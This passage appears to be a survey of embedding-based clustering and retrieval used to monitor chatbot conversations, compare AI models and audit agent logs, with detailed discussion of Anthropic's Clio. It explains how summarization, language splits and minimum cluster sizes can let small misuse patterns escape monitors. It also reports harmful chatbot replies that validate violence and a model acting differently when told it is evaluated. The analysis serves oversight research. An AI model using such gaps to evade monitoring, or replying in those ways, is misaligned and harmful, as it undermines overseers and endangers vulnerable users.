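Analysts can rerun the analysis to check whether a split between clusters depends on chance or on a particular model. They can change the embedding model, the settings or the random seed, which matters because UMAP uses random numbers, and compare the resulting clusters using the adjusted Rand index. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) notes that a popular tool built on UMAP and HDBSCAN can give different results even with the same settings. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections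 with Ensembles* (2026) proposes drawing many projections, some from slightly altered data, to show readers which clusters persist and which points move.

The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation for the split | Within one topic | Text rewritten in the other style | Other seeds and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources cover different topics | Source information mostly disappears | Text usually stays in its cluster | Split persists |
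| Style or format | Source information remains | Text often changes cluster | Split often persists |
| Chance in the projection | No consistent pattern | Text moves no more often than a plain paraphrase | Split changes |

An analyst can't tell from stability alone whether clusters reflect topic or style. Source affected the clusters of all ten models in Fan and colleagues' tests, so a split by source can persist across many models.

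## Monitoring conversations by clustering summaries

An AI company that wants to know how people use its chatbot can't have staff read millions of conversations, and many users wouldn't want it to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio to map the conversations. The research maps in earlier sections embedded the original text, while Clio embeds a summary of each conversation written by a language model. Summarizing should remove much of the influence of style, length and language, but it also makes the map depend on how the model writes its summaries.

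### From a conversation to a named cluster

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system in five steps:

1. **Facets.** Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, which languages appear, and how concerning the exchange is on a scale from 1 to 5. Each answer is a *facet*. Software calculates simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
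2. **Embedding.** MPNet, the model that Shrestha and colleagues used for their map of bias research, embeds the answer to one open-ended question.
3. **Clustering.** K-means groups the embeddings, sometimes into many thousands of clusters.
4. **Naming.** Claude reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a name and description that set the cluster apart.
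5. **Hierarchy.** Software embeds the names and descriptions and gathers them into neighborhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, removes duplicates and assigns every cluster to a category. The process repeats until the top level is small enough to browse. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top of a three-level hierarchy, the middle level has about 100.

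K-means works on all 768 dimensions here. UMAP only draws the picture that analysts browse, so its distortions can mislead them but don't change the clusters.

Several steps protect privacy. Claude leaves names and other identifying details out of both the summaries and the cluster descriptions. Software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic hasn't said what the minimum size is, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on Clio, uses 50 conversations as an example. Claude then checks the descriptions of the remaining clusters. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10 percent of the conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

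Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only the aggregated results.

### What a summary removes

Claude has to write each summary in English, in at most two sentences, without proper nouns. For the question about the user's request, the software supplies the opening words, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". So a long exchange in Japanese and a one-line question in English slang get summaries in much the same form. In the additive model of Fan and colleagues, the terms for language, length and style would then be nearly the same for every summary. A component that all embeddings share cancels out when k-means measures the distance between them.

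In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) built a simplified version of Clio. They gave a similar reason for summarizing first: conversations with similar content but different structure would get closer embeddings.

Summarizing also lets the analyst choose what "similar" means. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the question Claude is asked determines which conversations end up close together. An analyst can ask about the topic to get a map of topics, or about the user's prompting style to get a map of styles. With raw text, the embedding model's training determines which conversations count as similar, in ways the analyst may not know.

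### What the summarizer adds and leaves out

The way Claude words its summaries can confound the clustering. If two people ask for the same help with a spreadsheet, one summary might begin "fix a formula" and the other "explain how to analyze sales data". Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), warns that such variation can split one topic across several clusters, and that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters.

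A summarizer's habits distort the clusters less when they affect every summary equally. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays before and after a language model revised them, and found that revision moved their embeddings in a common direction. If a summarizer moved every conversation's embedding by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them wouldn't change. But if a company switched to a new summarizer between March and April, the summaries from the two months could form separate clusters, and an analyst might conclude that users had changed their behavior.

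Summaries also leave things out. Anthropic staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones were of long conversations on several topics, where Claude omitted some requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. The privacy rules can also hide clusters about particular public figures or organizations.

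Tamkin and colleagues warn that Claude may misread slang or miss sarcasm. Dialect could cause similar problems, as it did for the language model in the email assistant that Chen and colleagues tested.

### Accuracy across 15 languages

To test the whole system, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics, with narrower subjects within each. They varied the length, tone and language at random. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without being given their topics, and Claude then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting of the 20 topics. This placed 94 percent of the conversations under their true topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

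The figure was 84 percent on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects in 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness about such material explains part of the drop. Some of the categories also overlapped.

Accuracy on the ordinary conversations ranged from 92.7 percent for Georgian to 95.4 percent for English. With about 1,300 conversations in each language, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.3 points between the best and worst of 15 languages, so the observed gap of 2.7 points is little sign of a real difference. However, Claude wrote the test conversations, which probably contain less slang and dialect and fewer errors than real ones. Tamkin and colleagues also don't break down accuracy by language for the harmful set, which matters more for monitoring.

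The accuracy score also can't detect when a topic has split across clusters. Suppose 100 conversations about mortgages form five clusters, one for each language. Claude would assign all five clusters to "financial planning", and all 100 conversations would count as correct. The test therefore shows that clusters seldom mix broad topics, but not that conversations on the same subject end up together. Anthropic knows the subject and language of every synthetic conversation, so it could measure the mutual information between cluster and language within each subject, as in the previous section.

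Splitting would also affect Clio's findings about real users. In a sample of 2.3 million conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that people writing in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. They caution that several clusters may describe the same behavior, so similar clusters may have a different mix of languages. If Claude summarized Japanese conversations about elder care slightly differently from English ones, k-means could put them in separate clusters. An analyst who looked only at the Japanese cluster would then overestimate how much more often people discuss elder care in Japanese than in English.

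### Summaries compared with full text

No published test seems to compare Clio's clusters with clusters made from the full text of the same conversations. The closest evidence comes from other collections.

*Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-speaking language models, grouped users' prompts by task. Embedding the raw prompts with a multilingual E5 model did not work well, because the longer a prompt was, the more its embedding reflected the subject matter instead of the task. The researchers therefore had a language model write a short definition of each task, such as "debug code", and joined the definition's embedding to that of the original prompt. This supports describing a text before clustering it, although the final embeddings still included the raw prompt.

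Khandelwal (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Text Summarization on Topic Modeling*, made a more direct comparison. She ran the same clustering software on full texts, on summaries of 20 to 30 words and on summaries of 60 to 80 words. *Diversity* is the share of unique words among the keywords for all topics, and *coherence* measures how closely the keywords for one topic are associated in the documents:

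| Input | BBC News: diversity | BBC News: coherence | Newsgroups: diversity | Newsgroups: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.940 | 0.694 | 0.959 | 0.676 |
| Short summaries | 0.947 | 0.693 | 0.988 | 0.664 |
| Long summaries | 0.974 | 0.664 | 0.957 | 0.536 |

Summaries raised diversity slightly in three of four cases and never raised coherence. Khandelwal's discussion reverses the results for short and long summaries, so either the discussion or the results may be mislabeled. More importantly, neither score uses the topic labels that both collections have, so the results can't show whether summarizing put more texts in the right group.

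*Dial-In LLM* (2024) used customer service dialogues labeled by intent. Adding keyphrases written by a language model made the clusters match those labels better. But some keyphrases distorted what the customer had said, and a separate score for cluster quality fell slightly.

A better test would be to cluster Anthropic's synthetic conversations twice, once from summaries and once from the full text, and compare both results with the conversations' known subjects.

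### A pattern of 60 conversations

An imaginary example shows how a split can hide misuse. Suppose 60 conversations in a sample follow one harmful pattern, with 20 in each of three languages, and the software drops any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations:

| What k-means does | Cluster sizes | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Groups all 60 together | 60 | One cluster that shows the pattern |
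| Makes one cluster per language | 20, 20, 20 | Nothing |
| Puts each 20 with 80 ordinary conversations in the same language | 100, 100, 100 | Three clusters, each 20 percent harmful |

Writing every summary in English makes the first outcome more likely. The third outcome is plausible even without any language effect, because k-means may not give a small pattern its own cluster. Anthropic's estimate of Clio's running costs assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster, and Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release. In the third row, about 10 of the 50 summaries that Claude reads before naming a cluster would show the harmful pattern. The prompt encourages Claude to describe harmful behavior specifically, so the name might mention the pattern, but it might not.

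Ordinary errors can also push a cluster below the minimum size when the pattern is only slightly above it. Suppose each of the 60 conversations independently has an 84 percent chance of joining the right cluster, the same as Clio's accuracy on harmful synthetic conversations. The cluster would then contain fewer than 50 of them about 36 percent of the time. If each had a 94 percent chance, this would almost never happen. These estimates may be optimistic, because Clio's accuracy scores are for broad categories, and a specific pattern is harder to group correctly.

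Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum when its safety staff search for misuse. In the second row, they would get all three clusters, but would still have to notice them among thousands of others and recognize that they belong together. The minimum does apply to research studies. Anthropic gives its safety staff aggregated data on violations found in those studies, so a pattern below the minimum wouldn't reach them that way.

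Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the 2026 results and failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic responded that it plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies. A higher minimum would protect privacy better but hide more small patterns.

### Misuse and classifier errors

Clio has helped Anthropic find misuse that is hard to see in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but staff investigated the cluster, concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts using the same elaborate prompt structure. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after releasing a model that could operate a computer,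 and before the 2024 U.S. elections.

In the role-play case, the form of the prompts was evidence of coordination. A summary of what users asked for would discard most of that evidence, so removing style makes it harder for investigators to find automated accounts. Staff can recover the evidence by reading the original conversations, but they first need some other reason to look at the cluster.

Anthropic also uses Clio to check its safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations and compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and staff looked for mistakes where they differed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés and players of Dungeons & Dragons discussing how much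 damage a sword does. They had also missed some sexually explicit material in translation requests.

This comparison assumes that Claude's concern scores are correct. On the 200 conversations that staff also rated, Claude's scores and the staff's had a rank correlation of 0.84, which is good but leaves room for error. If Claude and a classifier both misjudged conversations in some dialect in the same way, the comparison would not show the error.

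These cases show that clustering summaries can reveal real misuse, but not how much misuse it misses, because Anthropic reports only what it found. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a behavior is absent and isn't suited to finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic treats Clio's output as a lead for people to investigate, and at the time of the 2024 paper it did not automatically ban accounts based on clusters alone.

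### Unknown patterns and known ones

Clustering is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. To build a classifier, someone has to describe the harm or collect examples of it, and Anthropic could hardly have done that for a spam network it didn't know about. Once staff have found a pattern, a classifier can check each conversation for it separately. If a classifier caught 18, 16 and 14 of the 20 harmful conversations in each of the example's three languages, it would find 48 of the 60, no matter how k-means had grouped them.

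But when a harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. If 48 conversations in a sample of 250,000 were harmful, a classifier that caught all 48 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would also produce about 2,500 false alarms. Clustering the flagged conversations could help staff sort them, and Tamkin and colleagues used this method to find groups of false positives.

Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common a behavior is, and using clusters to learn what each category contains. This is partly because cluster sizes change from run to run, and partly because Claude tends to exaggerate in its descriptions. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", and if asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will give an answer even when nothing did. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's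 questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading clusters. Such errors are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations.

Language models can also help detect unexpected harms without embeddings. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic that summarizes each interaction, then combines hundreds of those summaries, usually from one user, into a report. The report rates the potential harm and cites examples for staff to check. The system flagged suspicious purchases that its written instructions didn't specifically cover. Staff judged 96 percent of the interaction summaries accurate enough to assess harm, and 98 percent complete enough. But a report on one user wouldn't reveal a link between 60 conversations from 60 accounts, and Sumers and colleagues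 see Clio as the tool for finding patterns across many users.

A newer system from Google also tries to find those patterns without embeddings. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALLIOPE* that it is wasteful to have a language model write detailed summaries, reduce them to embeddings, and then have a model work out what the resulting clusters mean. In Calliope, a language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. Software counts the keywords, and the model proposes a list of topics based on the most common ones. The model then assigns each summary to a topic, and the process repeats within each topic to find subtopics.

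Calliope matched labeled categories better than Urania, Google's earlier system, which, unlike Calliope, uses embeddings. When a language model judged the conversation groupings without seeing the cluster names, the two systems performed similarly. Both add random noise to protect privacy, and the noise harms Urania's clustering more when privacy is strict, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing embeddings.

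Calliope should be less likely to split conversations by language or wording, because the model assigns each one to a named topic instead of relying on embedding distances. But a small pattern can still go unnoticed if its keywords are too rare to make the list. Calliope also depends on summaries, so if the model summarizes a conversation in a dialect incorrectly, it could still put that conversation under the wrong topic.

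## Comparing AI models by embedding their answers

Researchers also embed chatbots' answers to learn how AI models differ and where they fail. Like human authors, models have recognizable habits of wording, length and format. An analyst who embeds several models' answers to look for differences in values or safety may therefore get a map of these habits instead.

### Identifying the model behind an answer

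Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chatbots (2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). They took 10,000 answers from each and trained an existing embedding model to identify which chatbot wrote each answer. On new answers, it was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the answers came from four sizes of a single model, Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

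A repeat of the test on four smaller models from different developers measured how much length and format matter. Accuracy was originally 96.3 percent for these models. It was still 93.0 percent when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4 percent when it asked for plain text without lists or bold type.

They also altered the five chatbots' answers and trained a classifier on each altered version:

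| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for all other text | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

These figures can't be added up to give separate shares for wording, format and content, because the signals overlap. Formatting alone is enough to identify the model behind most answers, yet removing it lowers accuracy only slightly because word choice also identifies the model. For example, ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to the text" and "based on".

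### Wording and content

Paraphrases and translations can preserve much of an answer's style, so Sun and colleagues go too far when they conclude from them that meaning matters more than exact word choice. A paraphrase can keep the headings, the length and the order of the points, and "Certainly!" is still a stock opening when translated into Chinese.

The summaries are a stricter test because they remove most of the format and phrasing. Using them cuts the classifier's advantage over guessing by about half. The remaining advantage probably comes partly from which points a model makes and how much detail it gives. It may still overstate the role of content, since a summary can reuse words from the original.

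Training also changed the embedding model itself, whereas a map normally uses an embedding model as it comes. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a test closer to that situation. They left OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its embeddings, using answers from eight newer models, where guessing would give 12.5 percent:

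| Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 66.0% |
| Cropped at both ends, without formatting, capitals or punctuation | 50.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 57.8% |
| Paraphrased, then cropped and stripped in the same way | 41.9% |

Ordinary embeddings therefore record which model wrote a text, partly through its surface form. A classifier using counts of words and short character strings did better on the original answers, at 80.1 percent.

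Some of the difference between models' embeddings can reflect a real difference in content. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) studied what models write about when nobody assigns a subject. DeepSeek models wrote almost no creative fiction or poetry, while Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. A linear classifier given the embedding of a single text identified the model family 80.4 percent of the time and the individual model 49.6 percent of the time.

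### From a trained classifier to a map

Even if a classifier can find a signal in the embeddings, clustering may not group texts by it, because k-means splits texts along whatever varies most, as in the four-text example.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. On the first, the averages for two models are 4 apart, and each model's answers have a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that cuts halfway between the averages would identify the right model 97.7 percent of the time. On the second, the averages for two topics are 20 apart. Splitting answers into two equal groups whose averages are D apart reduces the within-cluster sum of squares by D²/4 per answer, which is 4 for a split by model and 100 for a split by topic. With k = 2, k-means would therefore split the answers by topic, and each cluster would contain equal numbers of answers from each model.

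With k = 4, however, it would split each topic by model, because that is the largest difference left.

House style also becomes more prominent when an analyst removes the topic. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to each prompt and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 66.0 to 83.8 percent. They didn't cluster the answers, but in the two-coordinate example the same subtraction would make k-means split by model even with k = 2. Comparing models prompt by prompt is a sensible way to keep the subject constant, but it makes house style a larger share of the remaining variation.

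The effect also depends on the task. A classifier that used all the features and was trained on other sets of prompts identified the model behind 95.3 percent of answers that gave arguments or advice, but only 35.9 percent of those that rewrote a text. Analysts are also likely to look for differences in values in advice, so the risk of mistaking style for values may be greatest there.

### Harmful replies from four models

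In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) clustered answers to find out how chatbots harm vulnerable people. They started from 18 reported cases of severe harm, such as suicides that followed long conversations with a chatbot. GPT-5 expanded these into 2,160 scenarios and wrote the user's messages for each. The replies came from GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale, a model that hobbyists use for role-play. GPT-5-mini classified 51,693 of the replies as making the user's situation worse.

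The researchers embedded each of these replies together with the user's message, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They ran k-means on all the embeddings and again within each resulting group, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. This gave four groups containing 15 clusters, which GPT-5-mini named:

| Group | Replies | Most common scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional minimization | 18,150 | Psychosis (38.4%), suicide (20.6%) |
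| Maladaptive support patterns | 15,396 | Addiction (55.0%) |
| Aggression escalation | 11,612 | Homicide (87.1%) |
| Eating disorder enablement | 6,535 | Anorexia (94.3%) |

At this level, the map largely groups texts by the subject of the conversation. This is expected, because every embedded text included the user's message and all four models answered the same messages. The groups may therefore reflect what users discussed as much as how the chatbots failed.

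The smaller clusters have a similar problem. GPT-5-mini gave three of the 15 the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress". One mostly concerns psychosis, another draws most of its replies from suicide and depression scenarios, and the third mostly concerns addiction. GPT-5 wrote 68.6 percent of the replies in the addiction cluster. If the name is accurate, k-means split one kind of failure into three clusters by subject and perhaps by model.

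House style is a more likely influence inside the aggression group, which has two clusters. Gemma wrote 74.0 percent of the replies in one, and Euryale wrote 59.6 percent of those in the other. The published percentages imply that about 89 percent of Gemma's replies in the group fell into the first cluster and about 83 percent of Euryale's into the second. Yet the two clusters have similar descriptions. Replies in one validate anger and a desire for revenge, and replies in the other validate frustration and aggression.

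In one scenario, a girl wrote that she had shoved her father into a table and that he had gone quiet. Gemma told her it was "so proud" of her for standing up for herself, and Euryale said it was "impressed" that she had. The replies are worded differently but do much the same harm. Still, Gemma may encourage revenge more often than Euryale, in which case the two clusters would reflect a real difference in behavior.

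Separation by model is clearly informative in another cluster. Llama wrote 98.4 percent of the cluster's 810 replies, nearly all of which were the refusal "I can't help with that." This cluster reflects a real habit of Llama's that matters for safety.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that the gaps between groups in a UMAP plot confirm that the harm patterns differ in meaning and aren't artifacts of the method. But the plot uses the same embeddings as the clustering, so it could show the same gaps whether they came from the user's subject, the chatbot's behavior or its prose.

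Several checks would help tell these apart. Embedding the replies without the user's messages would show how much the groups depend on subject. The researchers adapted their method from Clio but skipped its summarizing step and embedded the conversations directly. They could also add that step and cluster short statements of what each reply encouraged the user to do. The earlier tests for research maps would work here too. Clinicians could label the failures in a sample of homicide scenarios to check whether clusters still predict which model wrote a reply within one kind of failure, and the researchers could rewrite some of Gemma's replies in Euryale's style.

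Using LEACE to erase information about which model wrote each answer would be a poor substitute for these checks, because it could also remove real differences such as Llama's refusals. The overall counts of harmful replies don't depend on embeddings, so they don't have this problem. GPT-5 wrote 8.5 percent of the harmful replies and Euryale wrote 40.6 percent.

### Embeddings with labeled features

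An analyst could avoid some of these problems by choosing which properties count toward similarity. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal state into separate, labeled parts. They used one that the AI company Goodfire had trained on a collection of real chatbot conversations. The method has five steps:

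1. **Reading.** Llama 3.3 70B, the *reader model*, processes the text. Software records its activations, a list of numbers x for each token, at one layer. The reader can process text from any source, so the analyst doesn't need access to the inside of the models under comparison.
2. **Decomposition.** The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, a = σ(W₁x + b₁), and then reconstructs the original as x̂ = W₂a + b₂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping nearly all of the 65,536 numbers in a at zero. Each position in the list, called a *feature*, then tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs.
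3. **Labeling.** A language model compares ten passages that activate a feature with ten that don't, and writes a label.
4. **Pooling.** For each feature, the software keeps the highest value that any token in the text produced. The resulting list is the text's embedding.
5. **Filtering.** The analyst describes the property of interest, and the software keeps only the features with the most closely related labels.

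For clustering, Jiang and colleagues record only whether each feature is present in a text. They compare two texts using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features both texts have divided by the number that at least one has.

An imaginary example shows what filtering can do. Three chatbots answer a user who wants to stop taking an antidepressant:

| Answer | Features about the advice | Features about the form |
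|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends a doctor, warns of risks | Headings, bullets, bold type, offer of more help |
| B | Recommends a doctor, warns of risks | Plain prose, short answer |
| C | Encourages stopping at once | Headings, bullets, bold type, offer of more help |

With all the features, A and B share two of eight, a similarity of 0.25, while A and C share four of seven, a similarity of 0.57. A, the careful answer, therefore looks more like C, a reckless answer in the same format, than like B, which gives the same advice. If the analyst keeps only the features about advice, the similarity is 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C.

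### Clustering by a chosen property

For a test with known answers, Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they focused on the past, present or future. Filtered features separated the paragraphs by each property more precisely than ordinary dense embeddings did. An embedding model that accepts written instructions also sorted the paragraphs mostly by topic, whatever the instruction.

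They then clustered 1,000 solutions to school math problems. Dense embeddings grouped the solutions by problem topic, such as time, money or counting objects. After filtering for features related to step-by-step reasoning, solutions in one cluster used words like "first" and "then", those in another used connectors such as "so" and "since", and those in a third went straight through the calculation. This grouping is new, but it shows more about how the solutions were worded than about the reasoning behind them. Filtering for a property by name doesn't guarantee that the clusters will reflect it.

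The new clusters were also somewhat harder to tell apart. Using only the cluster descriptions, a language model assigned 55 to 75 percent of the texts in each new cluster to the correct one, compared with 42, 94 and 98 percent for the dense clusters.

Without a filter, sparse autoencoder embeddings can be more sensitive to form than dense ones. Dense embeddings grouped film descriptions roughly by genre and theme, while the full set of sparse autoencoder features grouped them by how they were written, with one cluster for descriptions that began with "A" or "An" and another for those that began with "The story of". The published accuracy scores for the two sets of clusters are identical, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used to judge which set is clearer.

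The method failed to recover known sentiment and emotion labels for tweets, as did dense embeddings. No filter that Jiang and colleagues tried worked well. They suggest that an autoencoder might have many features for sadness and few for surprise, so clustering separates kinds of sadness instead of separating sadness from surprise. The autoencoder's training therefore still affects which texts count as similar, even after the analyst has chosen a property.

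### Searching for how a text behaves

Researchers can also use the same features to search for texts that *have* a property rather than texts that discuss it. For a query about a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an OpenAI embedding model returned a passage about corrupted context memory, while the autoencoder returned text that kept repeating a French phrase.

Jiang and colleagues tested 30 to 50 such queries on each of six collections of 10,000 texts, with a language model deciding which texts were relevant. *Average precision* takes the share of relevant texts among the results down to each relevant one, then averages those shares, so 1 means that every relevant text ranked above every irrelevant one. The dense method in this comparison searched with example phrases that a language model had written for each query. The table gives the mean over all queries:

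| Collection | Dense embeddings | Sparse autoencoder | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| Mixed documents (the Pile) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The autoencoder was clearly better on three collections, about equal on two and worse on users' prompts. Combining the rankings gave the best result on every collection except reasoning traces, so the two methods seem to find different texts.

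### What sets Grok-4 apart

Labeled features also allow models to be compared without clustering their answers. Software counts how many of each model's answers contain each feature and selects the features whose counts differ most between models. One language model turns these features into written hypotheses, and another checks every answer against the hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare Grok-4 with nine other leading models from 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts.

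Their main finding is that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the other models, by 20 percentage points in their summary. In one example, a riddle about eggs in a carton ended with the question of how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that no basket had been mentioned, answered under several interpretations and invited the user to clarify.

The fuller list of results makes it harder to tell how much of this difference reflects judgment. Grok-4 asked for more context 45.6 points more often than GPT-5, the next model, and offered further help 46.3 points more often, often in a closing line. The description of the first habit mentions phrases such as "let me know", so some of the difference could come from a house style of stock endings rather than from noticing ambiguity. Readers can see this possibility because the features have labels, whereas the distance between two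 dense embeddings would hide it.

Comparing prompts requires similar care. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, it gave structured, step-by-step explanations of coding problems about 22 points more often than with no such message. Telling it that it was deployed in production raised the rate by about 18 points, so the first result alone doesn't show that the model behaves differently under test.

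The method used fewer tokens than two alternatives in which a language model compared the answers directly. Comparing ten models took 3.5 million tokens, while the alternatives took 25.3 million and 27.5 million, seven to eight times as many. With only two sets of answers, the alternatives took about twice as many tokens. The advantage grows with the number of models because the software can reuse each answer's embedding. Token counts are only a rough guide to cost, since prices differ between models, and the method still costs more than dense embeddings.

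The features cost less than GPT-5 but didn't always give better results. In tests with known differences, GPT-5 scored 0.90 out of 1 at describing what set film genres apart, while the features scored 0.75. On differences in tone, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the features scored 0.80.

### Labels, length and missing features

A filter depends on feature labels, which can be misleading. For a query about brief *answers*, the best-matching feature was labeled "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses". It apparently responds to requests for brevity. Average precision on this query was 0.434, compared with 0.657 for dense embeddings.

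Length can also affect the comparison, because a feature counts as present in an answer even if it activates on only one token. If a feature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of activating on each token, it would appear in about 10 percent of 100-token answers and 63 percent of 1,000-token answers. A model that writes longer answers could therefore seem to have more of almost every property. Comparing answers of similar length would reduce this effect.

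The software that Jiang and colleagues used accepts at most 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words. That is enough for most chatbot answers but not for a long conversation or the record of an AI agent's work, where a problem may develop only over many steps. An analyst could split such a record into pieces, but then no single embedding would cover all of those steps.

For safety work, the most serious gap is that Goodfire, which supplied the autoencoder, deliberately removed features for harmful content. It reports removing about 3.5 percent of the features from this autoencoder and about 30 percent from one for a smaller Llama model. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, leaving 4,015 without labels. The reported removals would account for about 2,300 of those.

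Searches for harmful text did poorly. On the Pile, average precision was 0.063 for sexually explicit text, compared with 0.436 for dense embeddings, and 0.176 for angry or hostile language, compared with 0.462. The removals are a plausible cause but probably not the only one, since precision also fell from 0.759 to 0.197 on a harmless query for programming questions.

An analyst who used these features to compare harmful replies could therefore miss the differences that matter, and nothing in the results would show that a feature was missing. Testing the filter on replies with known harms would reveal some of the gaps. Goodfire also invites safety researchers to request access to the removed features.

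## Retrieval for oversight: short, early and literal matches

In retrieval for oversight, a person or language model judges a case from search results, such as policies, past decisions, incident reports or passages from an AI agent's logs. If a dense retriever ranks documents partly by their length, their wording or where the answer appears in them, the reviewer may never see the relevant one.

### Judging a new case by similar old ones

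In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CaseLaw, a content moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It judges a post in three steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model copies out the passages most likely to break the rules, typically six to eight. It adds a short summary of the main claim and labels for the topic and type of expression.
2. **Search.** Qwen3-Embedding-8B embeds this text, and software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 that moderators have labeled.
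3. **Vote.** Each case has its own similarity threshold. If the post reaches it, the case counts as one vote for its label, such as "safe" or "high-risk", and the label with the most votes wins. If the post reaches no threshold, it goes to a human.

When the rules change, moderators relabel the affected cases and leave the models alone.

The choice of text to embed makes a large difference to how many unsafe posts the system catches. On 2,000 posts, half of them unsafe, it caught 64.6 percent of the unsafe ones when it embedded whole posts, 72.5 percent when it embedded summaries and 85.2 percent when it used the extraction step. Lu and colleagues explain that whole posts contain too much irrelevant text, while summaries can lose the words that decide a case. But they also trained the extraction model on 100,000 annotated posts, which may account for some of its advantage.

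Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, apply a similar idea to agents' logs. Their system stores past logs with the correct verdict and a written explanation. For a new log, it finds the eight stored logs with the most similar embeddings, keeps the three that best match in setting, type of risk and behavior, and shows those to a language model, which decides whether the agent acted safely. On one benchmark, accuracy depended heavily on which past cases the model saw:

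| Past cases shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Three at random | 82.8% |
| The three most similar | 96.1% |
| All of them | 72.0% |

The stored cases came from the same benchmark as the test cases, so good matches were probably easier to find than they would be in practice. Search quality still limits how well a reviewer like this one can perform.

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier moderation system from Meta that always gives its classifier the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. The system finds them using Dragon RoBERTa, one of the embedding models in the tests below.

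### Document pairs that differ in one property

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured what dense retrievers favor. They started from Wikipedia articles in which people had marked individual facts, and turned the facts into questions such as "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" Each test used 250 questions, with two versions of a document for each:

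| Test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence plus other sentences from the article |
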